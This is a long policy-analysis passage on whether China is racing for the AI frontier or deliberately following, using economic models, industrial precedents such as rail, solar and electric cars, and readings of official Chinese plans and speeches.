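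### Races, waiting games and latecomers

In the classic economic models of a patent race, such as one that Glenn Loury published in 1979, no company chooses to stay a close second. Companies spend money on research to improve their chances of making a discovery first, and the winner gets the patent while the others get nothing. In 1983 Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues showed that unless a follower has some way to leapfrog the leader, it may drop out as soon as it falls even slightly behind, because the leader can always stay ahead.

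Easy copying changes the result. In 1988 Partha Dasgupta contrasted races with "waiting games", in which imitation is so cheap that each company would rather another went first. The cost of imitation varies. In 1981 Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues studied 48 new American products and found that imitating one cost about 65 percent as much as inventing it and took about 70 percent as long. Saving about a third of the cost wouldn't by itself persuade many companies to give up a large prize for coming first.

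A follower's progress also depends partly on having a leader to learn from. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes a follower that starts six months behind and advances partly on knowledge that leaks from the leader, until it overtakes. These assumptions describe a hypothetical follower and aren't evidence about China, but they seem realistic. If they are, closing a gap quickly doesn't show that a lab could keep up the same speed in the lead.

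Business writers are more positive about going second. In *Fast Second* (2005), Constantinos Markides and Paul Geroski advised large companies to let small pioneers open up a new market, and to move in when the product that most customers want is starting to take shape. The aim is to overtake the pioneers and, in the words of the book's subtitle, "dominate new markets".

Some Chinese research bears on timing, but it covers companies that use AI, not the labs that build it. He Xiaogang and Li Ningbo (2026), of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, studied listed Chinese companies from 2000 to 2023. They found that adopting AI faster increased a company's competitive advantage up to a point, then reduced it. Companies with more executives from an IT background could move faster before the costs outweighed the benefits. A moderate pace may therefore suit many companies, but a car-parts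 maker that adopts AI a year late doesn't let a rival set the terms of a new technology, as a lab that falls behind might.

Graylin prefers another model, the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. He thinks the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, on its own while China collects hares, which are practical uses of AI. The analogy makes Chinese caution look wise, but it assumes that neither country can build superintelligence alone, and many American developers think they can build it without China's help. The model fits better if one country could build the technology alone but couldn't make it safe alone, which is close to Graylin's reason for wanting cooperation.

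Chinese economists have a similar debate about whole countries. Justin Yifu Lin, of Peking University, argues that poorer countries have a latecomer advantage because they can import technologies for much less than rich countries paid to invent them. He says this can let them grow faster for decades, as long as they pick industries that suit their resources. He thinks governments get into trouble when they leap into industries their countries can't yet afford. Huang Ping reasons similarly about AI when he says China should concentrate on scaling up and selling applications.

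Yang Xiaokai, an economist at Monash University, replied in the early 2000s that being late can be a disadvantage. Because a latecomer can copy technology so easily, its government can put off the harder job of reforming its institutions, which for Yang meant constitutional limits on state power. The country grows quickly at first, but the delay harms it later. Lin answered that the countries Yang worried about had failed mainly because they chose the wrong industries, and that better institutions could come gradually.

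The founders of two Chinese AI companies have voiced a worry like Yang's, though about research habits rather than constitutions. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly told his AI staff that copying the abilities of Anthropic's Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly ever let them surpass it. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that without more originality China would "forever be a follower". AI Under Heaven compares this to the Soviet Union, where an official once ordered engineers to copy an American chip exactly, and the habit of copying helped keep the industry permanently behind. Zhang's and Liang's companies would be among those carrying out a strategy of following, and both men seem to regard permanent following as a trap.

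Lin's advantage also depends on someone being willing to sell. In *Paradigm reconstruction and China's experience of the latecomer advantage*, Yu, Huang and Huang (2026) write that the traditional benefits of coming late are eroding in the AI era, drawing partly on the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. They recommend that latecomers take a different path from the leader, as they believe DeepSeek did. On this view, following the leader's path has become a poor strategy for China.

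### A worked illustration

A simple model with invented numbers makes these disagreements easier to see. Suppose AI is a prize worth *V*. The country that finishes first gets a share *f*, and the country that finishes second gets the remaining 1 − *f*. A country that races pays *C* and finishes first with probability *p*. A country that follows pays only a fraction of that, *kC*, and is certain to finish second.

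Racing is then worth *pfV* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*V* − *C* on average, and following is worth (1 − *f*)*V* − *kC*. Subtracting one from the other shows that racing pays only if

*p*(2*f* − 1)*V* > (1 − *k*)*C*.

The left side is the extra prize a country can expect from trying to be first, and the right side is what it saves by following. If the prize splits evenly, *f* is one half and the left side is zero, so no country should race.

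If *V* = 1000, *C* = 300 and *k* = 0.3, following saves 210. With a one-in-five chance of winning, racing is worse than following even if the winner takes everything. With an even chance, racing is better if the winner's share is more than 0.71. The table shows how these thresholds move when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Racing pays at *p* = 0.2 if *f* exceeds | Racing pays at *p* = 0.5 if *f* exceeds |
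|---|---|---|
| *V* = 1000, *C* = 300, *k* = 0.3 | never pays | 0.71 |
| Copying costs more (*k* = 0.65) | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| The prize is larger (*V* = 3000) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Finishing second also does harm worth 600 | 0.73 | always pays if *f* is at least 0.5 |

If the winner's share is 0.8, a Chinese government with an even chance of winning would expect 200 from racing and 110 from following, so it would race. If American chip controls cut its chance to one in five, racing would be worth only 20 and it would follow. It would then be true both that China chose to follow and that the United States forced it to. A decision to follow at bad odds tells us little about whether China would like to lead. Its behavior when the odds improve is a better guide.

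The second row of the table implies that two of Washington's policies push China's choice of strategy in opposite directions. Chip controls make following more attractive because they reduce *p*, while measures against copying make it less attractive because they raise *k*. If China can no longer keep up easily by copying, it has more reason to try for the lead, even at poor odds. Both policies could still slow China down.

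The third row reflects much of the disagreement over AGI. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy and military power will set *V* very high, and may think even a small chance of first place is worth the money. Someone who agrees with Graylin that models are becoming commodities will put *f* near one half and see no reason to race. A Chinese official's choice would depend heavily on which view he accepted.

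The basic model omits military harm. It counts second place as a smaller prize, but a country that comes second in a military technology may be worse off than if nobody had built it. The last row adds a penalty for this, and racing then makes sense even at poor odds if the winner's share is fairly large. The model also treats China as a single decision-maker, although a start-up and a ministry would value the same prize very differently. It leaves out the leader's response too. American companies might race harder if they saw China racing, which would lower *p* again.

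It also covers only one round. In practice, following now could raise a country's chances later, because its engineers learn the technology, or lower them, because those engineers never learn to invent. China has faced this choice in several other industries.

### Where following has led China before

American Affairs argues that China became a peer of the United States by selling "good enough" products at very low prices and cornering the market for less sophisticated technologies. China has followed other countries in many industries, but it has seldom been content to stay behind.

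Japan opened the first high-speed rail line in 1964. China developed a fast train of its own, the China Star, which reached 321 kilometres an hour in a test in 2002. But from 2004 the railway ministry bought trains from Kawasaki, Alstom, Bombardier and later Siemens, and required those companies to share technology with Chinese manufacturers. This is a clear case of deliberate following, since China had a home-grown alternative. The following stage lasted roughly a decade. By the end of 2024 China had about 48,000 kilometres of high-speed line, more than two-thirds of the world's total, and had unveiled a prototype designed to carry passengers at 400 kilometres an hour.

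But the foreign train makers were willing to sell. American AI companies don't hand over their training methods as part of a sale, and Washington limits exports of the best chips. China can't repeat the 2004 bargain in AI, so it would have to follow without the leading companies' cooperation.

**Solar panels.** Bell Labs in the United States made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. China's export industry took off after Shi Zhengrong, who had trained in Australia, founded Suntech in 2001. Chinese manufacturers bought much of their early equipment abroad and sold most of their panels to subsidised customers in Germany and elsewhere. By 2022 China's share of every main stage of production was above 80 percent, according to the International Energy Agency. That same year the Chinese company LONGi set a world efficiency record for silicon cells, at 26.81 percent. In solar too, Chinese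 companies began as followers and went on to lead, first in cost and then in technology.

The solar industry is evidence against the idea that followers avoid bubbles. China let other countries pay for the early research, but it then had an investment bubble of its own. Chinese companies and local governments built far too many factories, prices collapsed, and Suntech's main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013.

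China followed other countries in petrol cars for decades and largely stayed behind. From the 1980s the government had foreign carmakers form joint ventures with Chinese ones, hoping the Chinese partners would learn from them. In 2020, Chinese brands still had only about 38 percent of China's passenger-car market. Beijing had not intended this, and the experience supports Yang's argument better than Lin's.

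China stopped being a follower in cars by moving early on a different technology. It funded research on electric cars from 2001 and began large subsidies in 2009, when Tesla had only recently started selling its first model and no country had a secure lead. In 2025 the Chinese company BYD sold about 2.26 million fully electric cars and Tesla about 1.64 million. Song-Chun Zhu, BIGAI's director, seems to want China to take a different path in AI too. According to The Economist, he told an audience in 2025 that if China merely follows the American path of computing power, algorithms and deployment, "we will always remain followers".

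Huang Ping cites high-speed rail and electric cars as proof that China excels at improving what others have invented. Both examples support that claim, but China went on to lead in both industries. If AI follows the same pattern, Huang's "not losing" would be a stage before China takes the lead.

China's nuclear arsenal is the best precedent for settling behind the leaders. China tested its first bomb in 1964. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads a few years later, and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in the 1980s. China kept a few hundred at most for decades, and in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s. Poverty can explain this in the 1960s, but by the 2000s China could easily have afforded more. In a 2010 article in *International Security*, Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros attributed the small force largely to the belief of Mao, Deng Xiaoping and their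 successors that a country needed only enough weapons to survive an attack and strike back.

China kept its nuclear arsenal small for about half a century, then began expanding it. In 2021 researchers spotted fields of new missile silos in satellite images. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s of warheads in 2024 and expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. Beijing has not fully explained the change, but many analysts think Chinese leaders came to doubt whether a small force would survive American precision weapons and missile defences.

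Applying this to AI requires some care, since a country with 200 warheads facing 31,000 is not a close second. China was content to be far behind because a few bombs that get through are enough to deter an attack. AI may have no equivalent threshold. If a rival's better model can find weaknesses in a country's power grid that the country's own models miss, being six months behind could be dangerous. Graylin would reply that such advantages vanish too quickly to matter much, and he notes that even America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Chinese leaders who agreed with him could sincerely prefer to be a close second in AI. But the new silos suggest that they would keep this preference only as long as they thought second place was safe.

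## The case that China is competing for something else

Some writers think China's leaders want more productive factories, stronger industries and foreign customers who rely on Chinese technology, and aren't aiming for any particular place at the AI frontier. They see the gap between the best Chinese and American models as a by-product of those efforts. This differs from choosing to stay a close second, because a country that follows on purpose still cares about its place and has to stay close enough to copy the leader.

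If American labs suddenly pulled two years ahead, a government trying to stay a close second would have to spend heavily to get back within reach, whereas a government competing for productivity would first ask whether its manufacturers were losing money or its cloud companies were losing customers because of the gap. It might then decide to do nothing.

### Efficiency, adoption and machines

In a commentary for Brookings, Kyle Chan describes three races, including one over efficiency, or getting more out of each chip. Many Chinese labs build "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a small part of the network for any given piece of text. DeepSeek's V3.2 also uses sparse attention, which lets it process a selection of the earlier text instead of all of it. Chan writes that V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. Alibaba and Moonshot store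 their models' numbers with fewer digits, which saves memory and can let a model run outside a large data centre. Chan concedes that distillation from American models may explain some of these results, but he doesn't think it explains all of them.

On physical products, Chan points to robotaxi companies such as WeRide and Pony.ai, which are expanding in cities worldwide, and to a ByteDance and ZTE phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself. Several Chinese companies are also trying to mass-produce humanoid robots. Chan thinks China has a sizable advantage here because its hardware suppliers overlap and its factories can make things cheaply at scale.

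The efficiency race Chan describes is weak evidence that China is competing for something else. He writes that Chinese companies are "also rushing to build world-class foundation models", and he attributes their approach mainly to government policy and a shortage of chips and money. A lab that badly wanted the best model but had few chips would do the same research. Robots are better evidence, because cheap motors don't help train a language model. According to China Innovation Watch, a newsletter, robotics received 38.2 percent of Chinese venture capital for AI in 2025.

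### The argument that China is not racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argue in an essay for The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target when the essay appeared in 2025. Beijing was instead paying for adoption, including computing power and data for small and medium-sized companies, in the hope of moving the economy away from cheap exports.

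Other reporting supports the point about advisers. According to ChinaTalk, as quoted by AEI, most delegates at the 2024 session of China's legislature regarded AGI as distant and detached from economic reality. Some delegates had cheered for an AGI "moonshot" a year earlier.

The essay's best evidence is how Beijing reacted to success. In 2024 Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that came close to the best Western ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that Beijing responded by putting more effort into promoting adoption. A government that wanted to be first might have concentrated money and chips on a bigger attempt instead.

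Their claim about national targets is now weaker, because the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence). A secret programme is also possible. In his September 2025 essay *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, takes seriously the suggestion that the public emphasis on applications is meant to hide one. But he replies that AI+ will be the Party's largest effort to mobilise scarce money, chips and talent, so its direction probably reflects the Party's real priorities.

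Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also want more American cooperation with China on AI risks, and their conclusion supports that goal. This is a reason for some caution, just as Anthropic's business interests were with the opposite argument.

### Ding's theory, and his doubts about China

A government could have a good reason not to care much about who builds the best model. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers, which have uses in almost every industry. Such a technology adds little to a country's growth until thousands of ordinary businesses have adopted it, which takes decades. Ding argues that the country that spreads the technology best therefore gains the most, even if another country invented it. The United States, for example,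 got more out of computers than Japan did because it spread them more widely through its economy.

The Soviet Union invented new technologies but struggled to spread them through its economy. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding writes that by 1970 the Soviet Union led the world in research spending as a share of national output. One study of nine fields of technology ranked it best at pioneering innovations and worst at getting its economy to adopt them. Americans who looked at Sputnik and the number of Soviet scientists expected the country to become a technological giant, but its productivity later stalled.

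Ding's theory is about what benefits a country, and a government could disagree with it, but Chinese officials seem to think along similar lines. Kong and Li (2026) write in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* that the recommendations for the new Five-Year Plan treat AI as a general-purpose technology that will drive "new quality productive forces", Xi's phrase for growth through innovation.

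But Ding doesn't think China is good at diffusion. He says it has a "diffusion deficit", a gap between what it can invent and what its businesses use, and compares it to the Soviet Union of the 1960s. In the 2024 essay he noted that China ranked 83rd on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. He also counted universities able to train average AI engineers, by which he meant those with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. For 2020 and 2021 he found 29 in China and 159 in the United States.

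Ding still held his view in June 2026, when he told the Swiss bank UBS that it would be "very surprising" if China came to lead in spreading AI. He said Chinese companies trail far behind American ones in using cloud computing and keeping digital records, and are less willing to pay for language models.

Some of Ding's evidence looks dated. He listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, but the International Federation of Robotics counted 470 robots for every 10,000 Chinese factory workers in 2023, compared with 295 in the United States. Sheehan also disagrees with him about the longer record, and thinks China has spent 20 years using imported and home-grown technology to move into more valuable industries.

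If Ding is right on both counts, China has chosen the contest that matters but is losing it. Losing wouldn't show that Beijing wants something else, since governments often run campaigns to fix what they are bad at.

The theory has a more serious limit. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument concerned long-run economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A Chinese leader could accept everything Ding says about growth and still want the best model for use in cyberattacks.

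### The AI+ plan and its targets

The main official evidence for this reading is the AI+ plan of August 2025, in which the State Council (2025) ordered the "broad and deep integration" of AI into six fields.

| Field | Some of the uses listed |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for research, shared scientific datasets |
| Industry | Design, production and supply chains, farm robots, services such as finance and law |
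| Consumption | Smart cars, phones, home devices and wearables |
| People's livelihoods | Teaching, assisted diagnosis, care for children and the elderly |
| Governance | Government services, policing, pollution monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology and help for developing countries |

Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* concludes that Beijing's real race is against its demographic and economic problems. People over 60 make up about 22 percent of China's population, and forecasters expect that share to reach 32.5 percent by 2035. Beijing wants the economy to grow at least 4.5 percent a year over the same period, so each worker and machine will have to produce more.

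The plan does call for better models, in a later part on "basic support capabilities" that also covers data, computing power and talent. There the State Council asks for new model architectures, cheaper training methods and breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters. At Davos in January 2026, Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University, told a panel that nobody could find a word about AGI or chips in the plan, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. The plan does not mention AGI, but it does mention chips. Officials do want frontier research, though the order of the plan suggests that they regard it as an input to wider use.

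The plan's best-known targets are for the "penetration rate" of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Smart terminals are devices such as AI phones, cars and robots, and agents are programs that carry out tasks by themselves.

The State Council doesn't define the penetration rate, and summaries of the plan differ on what it covers. The Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) applies the 70 percent figure to terminals and agents. Lin's *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (2025), an article for the state-run Science and Technology Daily, applies it to all AI applications in the six fields. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, applies it to "applications such as" terminals and agents, which could include others. None of the three specifies whether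 this means 70 percent of people, companies or devices.

The target's difficulty depends on how it is measured. If it means people, about 980 million would have to use such products by 2027, and new phones with a built-in assistant might get China most of the way there. If it means companies that trust agents with part of their work, the target is far harder to meet. Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese specialists in law and policy, whether the figure covers only the six fields or the whole economy, and got different answers. He calls the targets "borderline impossible" and "more gestural than actual".

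Sheehan thinks such plans work as signals. The State Council announces a priority, and local officials, investors and universities rush to respond because they expect rewards. After the 2017 AI plan, for example, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI fund. He believes the AI plan and the 2015 "Internet+" campaign made a real difference.

Sheehan is less hopeful about AI+. Government revenue fell from about 25 percent of China's economy in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025, so many local governments have little to spend. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Putting AI into a factory's production process is also much harder than getting a restaurant to accept mobile payments. Sheehan sees some inexpensive ways the plan could help, such as making it politically safer for officials to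 experiment and encouraging courts to let AI companies train on copyrighted work. He thinks China may still spread AI quickly, but probably not because of this policy.

A follow-up plan for manufacturing has targets that are easier to count. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, calls for selecting 1,000 exemplary companies and creating a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. Officials also want manufacturers to make deep use of just three to five general-purpose large models, so they seem to expect a few strong developers to supply everyone.

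### Who is using Chinese AI

Consumers provide some of the best evidence of actual use. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use, counted about 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, more than double the figure a year earlier. But most of the services are free, and asking a chatbot for a recipe adds little to national productivity. ThePrint warned in February 2026 that large user numbers don't translate into lasting economic value.

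Evidence from businesses is much thinner. *Distinct Chinese pathway for AI growth highlighted* (Wang, 2026), a China Daily article, reports that 87 percent of Chinese companies planned to increase their investment in AI in 2025, and that many can't get from promising trials to measurable gains. Ding advises investors to discount surveys of this kind almost completely, because companies exaggerate and interpret the questions differently. He would rather look at how much text companies pay models to process, or whom they hire.

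State-owned companies are a particular worry because Beijing wants them to lead. In a 2022 survey cited by Trivium China, only 4.5 percent of their executives thought their digital projects were meeting expectations. Many of these companies rushed to install DeepSeek's models in early 2025, but Sheehan cites an assessment from a few months later that described the adoption as "shallow, narrow, and slow". The claim that AI is already remaking Chinese industry is therefore based mostly on plans.

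Chinese models clearly have users abroad. Chan reports that they have overtaken American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) cites an industry estimate that up to 80 percent of developers who use open-weight tools build on Chinese models. Downloads are an imperfect measure, since one company's servers can fetch the same model many times and most users pay its developer nothing. But they do show that foreign programmers choose these models when they have alternatives.

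### Why Chinese companies give their models away

Weak revenue at home is one reason for Chinese developers to publish their models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports what its authors heard at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July: Chinese customers pay for video generation, but text models and general assistants earn very little in China, and foreign demand has become the main source of growth.

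A free model can bring in foreign customers who later pay for related services. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, expects these to be cloud services and technical support. Low prices also attract customers. Osaji puts the cost of running Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at about $1.71 per million tokens (fragments of words), compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A lab with few chips also benefits when other people run its models on their own computers.

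Publishing the weights also makes it easier for foreigners to trust a Chinese company. A bank in Germany may not want to send its customers' data to a server in Hangzhou, but it can download a model and run it on its own servers. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese start-ups with plans abroad often resist selling shares to the state, because state ownership can put off foreign customers.

Another reason is recruitment, which Graylin gave as DeepSeek's motive. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that this attracts them to a company.

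The state encourages this openness, but it doesn't seem to have started it. In the AI+ plan, the State Council asks universities to consider giving students course credit for open-source work, and calls for open-source projects with international influence. According to Trivium China, DeepSeek's success persuaded officials that open models could win foreign users. Lab leaders in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that the government wasn't pressing them to stop publishing, and that Alibaba had kept some models closed for business reasons.

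Xi gave the opening speech at the same conference, and Loke considers it his clearest account so far of what China wants from AI. She thinks he has made openness a long-term strategy because he believes there are enough benefits to share. She also thinks he implicitly rejects the idea that a few months' lead could be decisive.

Beijing's behaviour since then has been harder to reconcile with openness. Earlier in July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) had reported that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) lists some of the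 draft's thresholds, including 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards.

The rules are still a draft, open to public comment until 15 November, and they exempt foreigners who use Chinese models over the internet. A few days after the proposal, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is keeping its open models available while making clear that it can cut them off.

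The top-ten threshold counts against the view that China's position at the frontier is only a by-product, because officials who didn't care about rank would have little reason to write it into an export rule. But the exemption for online services fits a government that wants foreign customers. Beijing seems to want the world to use Chinese AI while keeping control of the best of it.

### Whether diffusion needs the best models

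The main objection to this reading is that useful diffusion depends on very good models, so a country can't pursue one without the other. Hao Chen, a Harvard researcher who thinks diffusion is the real "end game", concedes much of this in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*. He says breakthroughs in frontier models are arguably the most important factor that everything else depends on. Humanoid robots, for example, need models that can judge distances and predict how objects will move, and today's language models are poor at this.

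Agents, which are central to the AI+ targets, illustrate the problem. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish about 82 percent of these tasks, while a model that is right 95 percent of the time will finish only 36 percent. A small difference in quality can therefore decide whether a company can use an agent at all. The Jamestown Foundation makes a stronger claim, that Beijing's pursuit of diffusion is also a pursuit of AGI, but a country may need strong models without needing to have the first or the best.

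Defenders of the reading reply that most users don't need the best model. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes China's strategy as a bet on cheap, "good enough" open models that spread through its own economy and into foreign markets. Airbnb's chief executive praised Qwen as "very good" as well as "fast and cheap", and answering a guest's question about a refund doesn't require the most capable model. The difficulties Sheehan and Ding describe also have little to do with model quality. For example, a factory that keeps its maintenance records on paper will gain almost nothing from a model that is six months newer.

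The reply works for customer service and office work, but less well for robots, scientific research and cyber defence, where the next improvement may make a new use possible. It also means China can't ignore the frontier, because standards for "good enough" rise as American models improve. A government that cared only about diffusion would still want its labs to stay fairly close to the frontier, which from outside would look much like choosing to stay a close second.

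China's use of computing power may help distinguish an effort to spread AI from an effort to compete at the frontier. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, describes a state effort to pool computing power nationally and get more companies to use the cloud, which spreads a scarce resource over many users. For their largest training runs, Chinese labs still rely mostly on advanced Nvidia chips that they access through partners abroad, according to Graylin and colleagues. The state's network seems meant to spread the use of AI, while the companies look elsewhere for the computing power to compete at the frontier.

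## What China's leaders have said they want

People who disagree about China's aims often quote different official texts. Those who see a race can cite Xi telling the Politburo to win the advantage in AI, and those who see restraint can cite a vice premier promising not to compete without limits. Both quotations are genuine, but some official texts bind Chinese officials much more than others.

### How to read a party text

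The most authoritative texts come from the top of the Party and include decisions of the Central Committee (roughly 200 senior officials), speeches by Xi, and official summaries of Politburo meetings, which China specialists call readouts. Plans from the State Council come next, followed by plans from individual ministries. A professor's article in People's Daily ranks well below all of these because it doesn't oblige anyone to spend money or change a policy.

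A five-year plan combines two of these levels. The Central Committee issues Recommendations, which government drafters expand into a long plan for the legislature to approve. The Beijing Municipal Education Commission's study reader for officials, *2026年两委机关理论学习摘编* (2026), reprints a speech in which Xi calls the latest Recommendations the guiding document (纲领性文件) for 2026 to 2030. A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* says that such plans usually affect who gets promoted, and that the well-known AI plan of 2017 isn't a five-year plan.

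In a February 2025 op-ed in People's Daily, Gao Wen, who runs a state laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition", as ChinaTalk reports. This shows what one well-connected adviser believes, but it would be stronger evidence of Beijing's views if the Politburo had adopted the phrase.

The choice of verb and the audience also matter. Chinese drafters who write 探索 ("explore") are asking for research without promising a result. 加快 ("accelerate") is stronger, and 抢占 ("seize") implies that rivals want the same thing. Leaders speaking to the Politburo are instructing officials, while those speaking to foreign guests have to reassure them.

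After the Politburo issues a brief statement on a new subject, ministries and party newspapers explain it, often more narrowly than outsiders first interpreted it. These explanations are useful because local officials act on them. But a text's rank only indicates how seriously officials must take it, and leaders can be insincere in a text of any rank.

### First-mover advantage, 2017 and 2018

The State Council opened its July 2017 plan by stating that China should build a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) in AI. It then set goals for three dates.

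| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications generally at a world-leading level | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

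By 2030 China was also to become the 世界主要人工智能创新中心, usually translated as "the world's primary AI innovation centre". Chinese has no articles, and 主要 can mean "main" or "major", so "a major world centre" is also possible. Singer and Sheehan (2025) choose the milder version, "a global leader", in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. Several countries could also be at a "world-leading level" at once. Even so, the government began by asking for a first-mover advantage, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to follow.

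In its plan, the State Council sought leadership by 2030 in AI theory, core technology, applications and industry. Singer and Sheehan write that Chinese leaders at the time understood AI mainly through specific uses, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, finds only one passing reference to artificial general intelligence (通用人工智能) in the plan, in a phrase about mathematical models and theories. The 2030 goal, which American officials often cite, predates the present contest over language models.

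China seems to have already reached its 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry. ECNS, a state-run news site, reports that the industry was expected to have exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. Officials may count the industry differently now, but China evidently didn't need the world's best model to reach the target.

Xi went further on the technology itself when the Politburo studied AI in October 2018. His remark about winning the global competition in technology is slightly weaker in Chinese. He spoke of winning the initiative (主动权) in that competition, meaning the ability to set the pace instead of reacting to others. But in the same speech he said he wanted China to be at the front in AI theory, hold the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI's core technologies, and have those technologies firmly in Chinese hands. He was asking for leadership in basic research, partly for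 self-reliance, and he has said nothing clearer in public about leading in AI technology itself.

According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese success in facial recognition and other fields between 2020 and 2022 persuaded many in the Party that China had largely caught up with the United States. Beijing felt confident enough to impose strict rules on its technology companies. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it became obvious that Chinese developers had fallen behind.

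### The Politburo's line on general AI

The Politburo responded in April 2023 with one sentence in the readout of a meeting about the economy. It asked officials to attach importance to developing general AI, create an environment for innovation, and guard against risks (要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险). The Politburo was presumably referring to the kind of model behind ChatGPT, but it didn't set a date or say what rank China should reach.

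Chan and ChinaTalk's skeptic both think the People's Daily article published a couple of months later settled what the Politburo meant, because it contrasted general AI with specialised AI. But the passage Chan quotes supports their reading less than he suggests. In it, People's Daily equated general AI with "strong AI" (强人工智能), a common term for machines with human-level intelligence, and described it as able to generalise 像人一样, "like a person". It then gave a much more modest example, a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task, which the better chatbots of 2023 could already do to some extent.

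The article probably lowered expectations, since nothing in the quoted passage suggests a machine that surpasses people at everything. But 通用人工智能 could still mean human-level AI there, so the article alone doesn't show that the term means "general-purpose AI".

How officials followed up is better evidence. According to ChinaTalk, the industry ministry included general AI in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and described projects whose target was data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025. American clusters at the time were about a hundred times larger. Chan found that Beijing's city government used "AI" and 通用人工智能 ("general AI") almost interchangeably in its 2023 measures.

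In the same month as the Politburo meeting, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules requiring AI developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules in July were softer. Singer and Sheehan attribute the change to a weak economy and a wish to catch up with American developers. This suggests that being behind bothered Beijing, but catching up would have mattered whether it wanted first place or a close second.

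### Advantage and restraint in 2025

Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, leads the Party's commission on science and technology. In early 2025 he said China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's skeptic takes this as proof that Beijing doesn't think it is in a race. The believer calls it diplomatic talk meant to calm American policymakers.

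Ding is senior enough for the remark to matter, but it is about how to compete. A country can reject unrestrained competition because it considers American spending wasteful or dangerous, and still hope to win. Refusing to follow trends could mean looking for a different route to the lead. At Davos that January, he compared AI safety to a car's brakes, saying a driver can't accelerate with confidence without them, which is an argument for going fast.

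The government's plans for 2025 were more practical. Premier Li Qiang consulted DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng on that year's Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of priorities. According to ChinaTalk, the report included wide use of large models, AI-enabled phones and computers, and the AI+ initiative, which was already in the previous year's report. It did not include an AGI programme, whether or not Liang had argued for one.

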